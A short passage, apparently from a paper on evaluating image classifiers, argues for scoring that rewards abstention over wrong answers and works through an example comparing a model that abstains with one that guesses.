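Credit for abstention is the only remedy in the table that changes what models should do. Tramèr and colleagues' definitions already include a "garbage class" for pictures that people cannot label, but scoring against it requires someone to find those pictures, whereas penalising wrong answers does not. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "cannot tell" earns 0, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose 40 of 100 items are uninformative, and Model A gets 48 of the valid ones right and 12 wrong. It scores 36 if it abstains on the other 40, and −4 if it guesses and gets them all wrong. A larger penalty would suit uses where confident mistakes are dangerous, but it would also favour models that refuse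 to label pictures most people could recognise, so researchers would need to report the abstention rate at each level alongside the score.
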